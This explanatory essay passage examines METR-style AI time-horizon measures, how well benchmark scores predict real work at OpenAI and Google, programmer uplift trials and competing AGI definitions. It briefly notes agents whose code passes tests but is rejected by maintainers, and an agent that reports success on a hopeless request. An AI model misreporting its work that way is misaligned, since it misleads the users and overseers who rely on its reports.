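2. Are one number for difficulty and one for ability enough? Models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, which suggests that a single scale captures a good deal. But Nguyen and Fithian still had to allow for extra agreement between runs, because the two numbers did not fully describe how a particular AI would do on a particular task.
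3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is it accurate? This may be the suite's weakest point. Most values come from timing people, but RE-Bench tasks have a fixed value of eight hours and experts set the values for 29% of the suite. In its March 2026 analysis, METR calculated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A rough correction for this noise lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.
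4. Does human time predict difficulty for AI? Yes across the whole suite, but poorly between two and 30 minutes.
5. Does the same increase in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale? No, because of the flat stretch.

A task suite could pass questions 4 and 5 even if its tasks don't resemble any real job. It could also pass them in one field and fail in another, so each kind of work needs to be tested separately.

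### Mathematics, computer use and video

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, applies the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, including METR's own suite. It found that time horizons grew at similar rates in many fields but differed greatly in length.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
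| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Driving, from data on Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by the distance between human interventions | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

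These differences can be extreme. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The levels are rough because many of the benchmarks had no human timings. For one set of mathematics problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions. For a set of programming puzzles, he relied on how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews. Some benchmarks published only an overall score, so the study assumed that their curves were as steep as the one for METR's own tasks.

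Where it had enough data, METR required a minimum slope of 0.25 before it would calculate a horizon. At a slope of 0.6, about the average for METR's suite, the odds of failure are about 35 times as high for a one-hour task as for a one-minute task. At a slope of 0.25, they are only about four times as high.

Video length seems to be a poor measure of how hard a question about the video is for an AI. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be a poor guide to what the model could do. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, since the questions are about the same length. It also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and difficulty, using a benchmark that marks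 the parts of each video needed for the answer. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the amount of relevant footage doubled, which is consistent with no effect.

But a person can skip through a video, so its length doesn't measure human working time. The result shows that a plausible substitute for working time can fail. The price of a job is another example, since o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming work. METR can't explain this second result, which is more troubling for it because the jobs resemble its own tasks and their price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

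Newer work on computer use also finds a weaker link between human working time and difficulty for AI than on METR's suite. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary desktop programs and estimates how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks classed as hard by human time, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of those classed as easy. Agents took more steps on the longer tasks, but their success also depended on reading the screen and operating the controls.

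*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compares how hard 1,676 tasks are for AI with how long they take humans. It finds a rank correlation of only about 0.42, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) report the largest test outside software. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and wrote one or two concrete examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers met that standard.

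Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In about half of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare support, they could not distinguish the effect of length from zero. When they analysed METR's data, the same increase in time lowered the log-odds by 1.08, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%.

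None of three possible explanations seems to fully account for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes very short tasks that models almost always pass, but its slope was still 0.99 without the shortest ones. Errors in the reported times could flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Giving each language model its own curve did not make the curves much steeper either.

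Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways. The field of work matters less, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs.

The task format may matter too. Each prompt contained all the information needed and asked for an answer of at most 700 words, with no files to open or colleagues to consult. If a job takes a person three days because the facts are scattered across an office, supplying those facts in the prompt removes most of the work that made it long. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about self-contained writing and analysis, but weaker evidence about agents that must find information themselves.

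A flat curve also makes doubling times misleading. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than most of METR's estimates. But on their curve, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that improves by two points doubles its horizon. On METR's suite, with a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon takes a gain of about 15 points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the success rate itself. For tasks of about an hour and a half, it rose from 60% to more than 70% between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. This is substantial progress, but it looks much less dramatic than the horizon's more than five doublings over the same period.

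### The case for human time

METR describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into "an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans". It does not claim that human time suits every kind of task, and it recommends reporting the plain percentage instead where longer tasks are not harder for models.

On software tasks, the argument for using human time is fairly strong. Human time predicts difficulty well over many doublings, and the bend that Nguyen and Fithian found affects only part of that range. *BRIDGE* applied the link between difficulty and human time to other benchmarks and found that the horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure. This support is only partly independent, because *BRIDGE* used METR's tasks to work out how to convert difficulty into time.

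Human time also gives the measure a unit that people understand, unlike an abstract index, so an employer can compare an agent with its programmers. The comparison is only rough, because people fail at these tasks too. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours on a task, but their horizon, calculated by the method used for models, was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up early. Even so, a model with a two-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a person with two hours to work on the task.

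Nguyen and Fithian also do not want to abandon the idea. They recommend publishing time horizons together with the curve that converts human time into difficulty, so that readers can see where equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty. They also see a great opportunity for capability anchoring in robotics, though human time may not be the best unit there.

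## Do the scores predict performance in real work?

METR's horizons come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and a program can grade most of these tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI contrasts them with much of the work people do. Evidence about that other work comes from software maintainers who reviewed agents' code, programmers who worked with and without AI, and AI companies' records of their own agents.

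### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy and gave each of the longer tasks in METR's original suite a point for every feature it had. For example, a task earned a point if the agent could make a mistake it could not undo, if the environment changed while the agent worked, or if the agent had to find information the instructions left out.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points.

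The tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues judged that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. If success kept falling by eight percentage points for each additional point of messiness, an agent that completed half of the tasks of average messiness would fail at almost every paper, even if the paper took a person no longer than those tasks. A linear trend is not reliable that far outside the data, but the suite clearly covers only the less messy part of the range.

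Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a tidier group and a messier one. Success rates were lower in the messier group but rose at a similar pace in both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and warns that people can read too much even into the shorter 80% horizons.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring contributes to this lack of realism. The alternative is holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole work as an employer or colleague would. METR compared the two methods in 2025 on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38% of them.

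The time horizon predicts that result well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, and with a typical slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 43% chance of success on a task of 1.3 hours. But the reviewers would not have merged any of the 15 changes they read. Changes that passed the tests often lacked new tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that repairing them would take 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task.

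Fifteen changes are too few to show that the true acceptance rate was zero. If it had been 18%, reviewers would still have rejected all 15 about one time in 20.

METR published a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers are strict and do not always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

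Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below their automatic ones. The maintainers objected to changes that were poorly written, broke other code or sometimes did not fix the original problem.

The agents had one attempt each and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Better instructions or a round of feedback might make many of the rejected changes acceptable, but somebody would have to provide them.

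### Programmers with and without AI

Reviewing and repairing an agent's work takes time, so an agent can complete many tasks and still not make its user faster. METR tested this with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

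The programmers took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%) when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown applies to tools that are now more than a year and a half old, and to people who knew their projects extremely well. These people accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reading and correcting the rest took time. The trial is still useful for comparison with test scores from the same period. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour on METR's suite, which might have led a manager to expect at least some time savings.

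METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. It published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

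Both intervals in the follow-up include no change. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join told METR they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

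This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for three of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the trial will show no effect. Many participants also had agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR now considers the original design unreliable.

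METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave every participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up in their work.

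Fixing the task prevents participants from holding back the work that AI helps with most. The pilot also shows that a newer model can save a person's time as well as score higher when the model works alone. But it compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it covers a single task on which progress can be timed. METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its main reports.

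### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe agents on work that their employees would have had to do anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company does this for its research staff, which includes managers and people who build research software. An AI agent reads records of coding sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and looks for evidence of whether the task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by estimated human time. Its chart of success rates leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

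The method avoids artificial tasks, but nobody times a person on the same work, and the classifier can misjudge a task's length and outcome. Leaving out uncertain cases may also remove much of the work that is hardest to check, such as deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.

In November, the company published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for two groups of tasks.

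| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks count only work that agents finished without human help, but OpenAI found in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days. The definition of the intern includes human direction, so the announcement is consistent with a much lower rate of unaided success.

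Success also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a training run mostly means comparing numbers with their expected values, while inference code has to be fast and correct and fit into a large existing system.

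These differences make the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so the rise may only reflect people getting better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI had already found in September that monitoring made up a growing share of what agents did. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of all others, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from about 35% to 45% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in the mix could also lower the success rate, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

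### Code changes at Google

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

The figure counts code changes, whatever their length, by whether a person was involved, so it isn't a failure rate. A change that needed one short correction counts the same as one that a programmer mostly wrote, and the agent may have saved programmers a lot of time on many of the 88%. The remaining 12% don't show how long a task an agent can do alone, because they may mostly be small routine edits.

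The two companies' headline figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's 46% is the share of tasks of a certain length that agents finished alone, while Google's 12% is the share of all code changes that people left entirely to AI. But both show that people remained involved in most of the work, even at companies with some of the strongest models and the most experience using them.

### A 33-fold gap

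The writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to test the time horizons that people infer from benchmarks. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into 80% time horizons on METR's scale and compared these with the 80% horizons in each company's own work. Naam found that the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

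He also estimated that the best models on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are fairer comparisons because they match the models on both sides.

Naam concludes that the charts built on METR's measure are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. In his view, real work is much messier than the tests, and the gap is growing.

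OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The two groups of tasks have typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each range). METR's curve has two parameters, so two success rates are just enough to fit it.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

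The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. It rose by only about 30% in seven months, which supports his argument that reliable performance on real work is improving slowly. But the 50% horizon grew more than 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months. That doubling time is between METR's long-run estimate of seven months and its more recent estimates of three to four.

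The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. The best models had a reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, 18 times as long as the 2 hours 13 minutes here. The gap at 80% is larger but less certain, because the 16-minute horizon is extrapolated. OpenAI's two success rates are for tasks of two to eight hours, and 16 minutes is about a tenth as long as the tasks in the shorter group.

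### Impossible tasks

Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, forget to give the agent access to a file or abandon the job halfway through. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, but nobody does this for everyday work.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on about 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94), which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. An agent with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours on possible tasks has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on those tasks, but only about five minutes when the impossible ones are included. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the agent could not have an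 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks lower the 50% horizon much less. In the same example, it falls from two hours to about 80 minutes when 15% of tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a fivefold gap at 80% but only a 1.5-fold gap at 50%, where the actual gap is about 18-fold. They may be an important part of the explanation for the gap in Naam's 80% comparison, but something else must explain most of the gap at 50%.

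The distinction between an impossible task and a failed one is not always useful to an employer, because many jobs involve noticing when a request makes no sense and asking about it. An agent that works for an hour on a hopeless request, or reports success on it, wastes its user's time.

### Delegation and whose hours count

The success rate depends on which tasks people choose to give agents. If OpenAI's researchers mostly delegate work they expect an agent to manage, the rate is higher than it would be across all their work, and the true gap is wider than Naam's. If they do easy jobs themselves because explaining them would take longer, the rate is too low. In its September data, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text agents produced. Some of the work that requires the most judgment is therefore largely missing from the figures, which probably makes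 the agents look better.

The estimates of human time may matter more. OpenAI's classifier may be estimating how long the company's own researchers would need, whereas METR measures how long newcomers take. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied at OpenAI, the internal 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours in newcomers' time, and the upper end of that range would eliminate the gap in 50% horizons.

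This explanation is plausible but untested. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, and METR's ratio comes from a handful of problems. Timing newcomers and insiders on a sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks would help show whether the explanation is right.

### Is ECI to blame?

Naam compared the companies' data with horizons he had inferred from ECI, not with horizons that METR had measured. That conversion is unreliable for a single model, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show, and it assumes that the relationship between ECI and horizons has not changed.

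The 33-fold estimate of the gap depends on ECI, but METR's own measurements also show a gap. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, in February 2026, was 1 hour 3 minutes. That is about five times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI, even though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models later in the year.

Naam also considers that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The internal data Anthropic has published can't settle this. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it measures something different from OpenAI's rate of unaided success. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's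 data for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Naam is right that a benchmark's 80% horizon is a poor guide to which jobs an agent will reliably finish alone in a real company. It is less clear that the benchmarks overstate the underlying ability by a factor of 33, because impossible tasks and differences in whose hours are counted could together explain most or all of the gap. Nobody has measured either one at OpenAI or Google. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this.

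### Tests of judgment

Another possible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning and benchmarks both tend to use work that a computer can check. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good or bad. Models may therefore improve faster on benchmarks than in jobs that require judgment.

METR tested this more directly in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The test is realistic because METR designs evaluations itself, so the graders know what they would use. But the result also depends on a single organisation's standards.

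METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations in this test useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The same summary reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a competent proposal passes even when researchers would not choose to build it. On that reading, the models improved a good deal in a year but had not yet produced anything METR wanted to use.

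In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check whether such an argument is good, so such a test needs human ratings as its standard. METR (2026) had probably used the same test two months earlier, when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR's test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of rated arguments.

METR has seen a similar contrast in its reviews of other models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it sometimes misunderstood nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. These mistakes are hard to catch with an ordinary scorer, because the person who writes the scorer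 has already decided what counts as success.

The gains on checkable work have continued since then. In a review published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a program can verify. The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

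Researchers who use agents every day described something similar in interviews for OpenAI's November report. They criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality output. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra for the report, and the researchers credited people with those ideas. But they said OpenAI's Codex agent helped produce key insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

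It will be hard to measure how quickly that advantage is shrinking. Skilled people must grade each judgment task, and they may disagree or change their standards as models improve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more creative tests but told *MIT Technology Review* that much more work is needed. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the November study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

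## Does success on long tasks show general intelligence?

METR found in November that models that did well on long software tasks still judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Results like this support the common objection that people treat time horizons as a measure of general intelligence when they measure ability at one family of tasks. Whether the objection holds depends on how far the skills behind long tasks carry over to other work, and on what "general" means.

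### Ngo's t-AGI

The idea of rating AI by how long tasks take humans is older than METR's measure. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposed treating AGI as a spectrum instead of a single threshold. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task and the system has no time limit.

| Time t | Examples of what a t-AGI must do better than most experts |
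|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, learn the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop an app, review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a startup, become proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale ends at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. In 2023 he rated existing systems as 1-second AGIs that were close to becoming 1-minute AGIs.

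A one-hour AGI would be far more capable than a model with a one-hour time horizon, because it would have to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, not just succeed half the time. The explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?* treats the two scales as one by using METR's seven-month doubling time as the time needed to get from a t-AGI to a 2t-AGI. But it also describes the systems of spring 2025 as 1-minute AGIs, although o3 already had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's suite.

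### The argument from long tasks

Ngo expected length to matter in every field because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can't collect as much data. If coherence is the main obstacle in every field, progress on it in one should help in others.

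The strongest argument that success on long tasks shows general intelligence rests on the skills those tasks demand. Someone who works on a problem for a day has to plan, remember what has failed, and notice and fix mistakes, and none of these skills is specific to programming. An agent that had only memorised solutions would get stuck as soon as a fix exposed a fault it had never seen. METR also found similar growth rates in several fields, which suggests a common cause.

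Extrapolating trends has also worked fairly well in practice. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the forecasts from his 2025 case for AGI by 2030 and found that they had been too slow. This is evidence that progress is fast, but not that it is equally fast in every area.

A reader of Ngo's essay objected that what a person does during a long task matters more than how long it takes. He said that summarising a 10,000-page book mostly takes a lot of reading, while a month of original work on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, requires building up a set of new concepts about a device unlike anything on the internet. He thought language models would never be able to do the lidar work. Ngo replied that month-long tasks would become possible closer together in time than people would otherwise expect,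 though not all at once.

METR's comparison of fields can be read as evidence for or against Ngo's view. In 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter than those for software, which looks like a serious problem for the view, but they trailed the software horizons by only about two years.

Software also makes it unusually easy for an agent to plan, remember and recover from mistakes. Error messages reveal many mistakes immediately, files preserve earlier work, and an agent can usually undo a change and try again. A negotiator who offends a client may not find out, and may not get a second chance. An agent may therefore have general skills that work well only in environments that support them. Reinforcement learning adds to software's advantage because developers can most easily train agents on work that a program can check.

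METR says on its results page that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do every intellectual task a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It describes AI capabilities as "uneven ('jagged') relative to humans" and adds that "most jobs are not composed of well-specified, algorithmic tasks."

### Performance, generality and autonomy

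Several definitions of AGI make breadth a separate requirement. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance |
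|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it an "Emerging AGI". They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people have meant by "AGI".

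"Levels of AGI" treats autonomy separately from ability. Its six levels of autonomy describe how people use a system, from using no AI to using a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people may still choose to use a very capable AI only as a consultant that answers when asked.

In these terms, a time horizon measures performance at a fixed, high level of autonomy, because the agent works alone in every run. It is weak evidence of generality, because most of the tasks come from a few technical fields. A system's horizon can therefore grow from an hour to a week without the system becoming any more general.

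Morris and colleagues also explain why generality is easier to disprove than to prove. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Showing that it is one would take a very broad test that people keep adding tasks to. The system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, though probably not all, since people aren't good at everything either. The paper does not include such a test. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the mental abilities that an AGI should match and argues that existing tests still miss much of human cognition.

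### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

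| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories. The tests include recalling the end of a story the user shared the day before, and applying a document format a team agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long texts to work from, one of several workarounds they call "capability contortions". This workaround is expensive, and they expect it to fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

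A time horizon can't reveal this weakness, because each run starts afresh and usually takes an agent much less time than a person. So a model can complete a task without needing to remember anything overnight, even if the same task takes a person two working days.

Strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another in the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average for this reason. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero in one ability would make its total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

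*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, credits the test for its breadth. Psychologists settled the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing only the areas where its model does well. But the test doesn't require a system to handle conditions it has never encountered.

### Learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns new skills. In his view, skill at a task shows little about intelligence if it came from huge amounts of practice. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC-AGI tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

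The first two versions of the test consist of visual puzzles. The test taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. A year later the winning score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

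ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the objects do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study of 458 people that produced the human figures, and presents the dataset as proof that we do not yet have AGI.

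The gap closed within six months. The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so solving puzzles from examples and learning by exploration are still partly separate abilities.

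Much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from letting the model remember its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had been puzzling because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard scaffold, which did not preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this scaffold reached about 99% on the public games without any change to the models.

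The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the 99.9% score on these grounds. The criticism is only partly fair. People remember why they made their last move, so letting a model keep its reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer. A scaffold that also supplies a method for discovering rules is harder to defend, because the test is partly meant to measure how well a model discovers rules. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard scaffold and the developers' own memory features, but believes a future AGI should succeed with the standard one.

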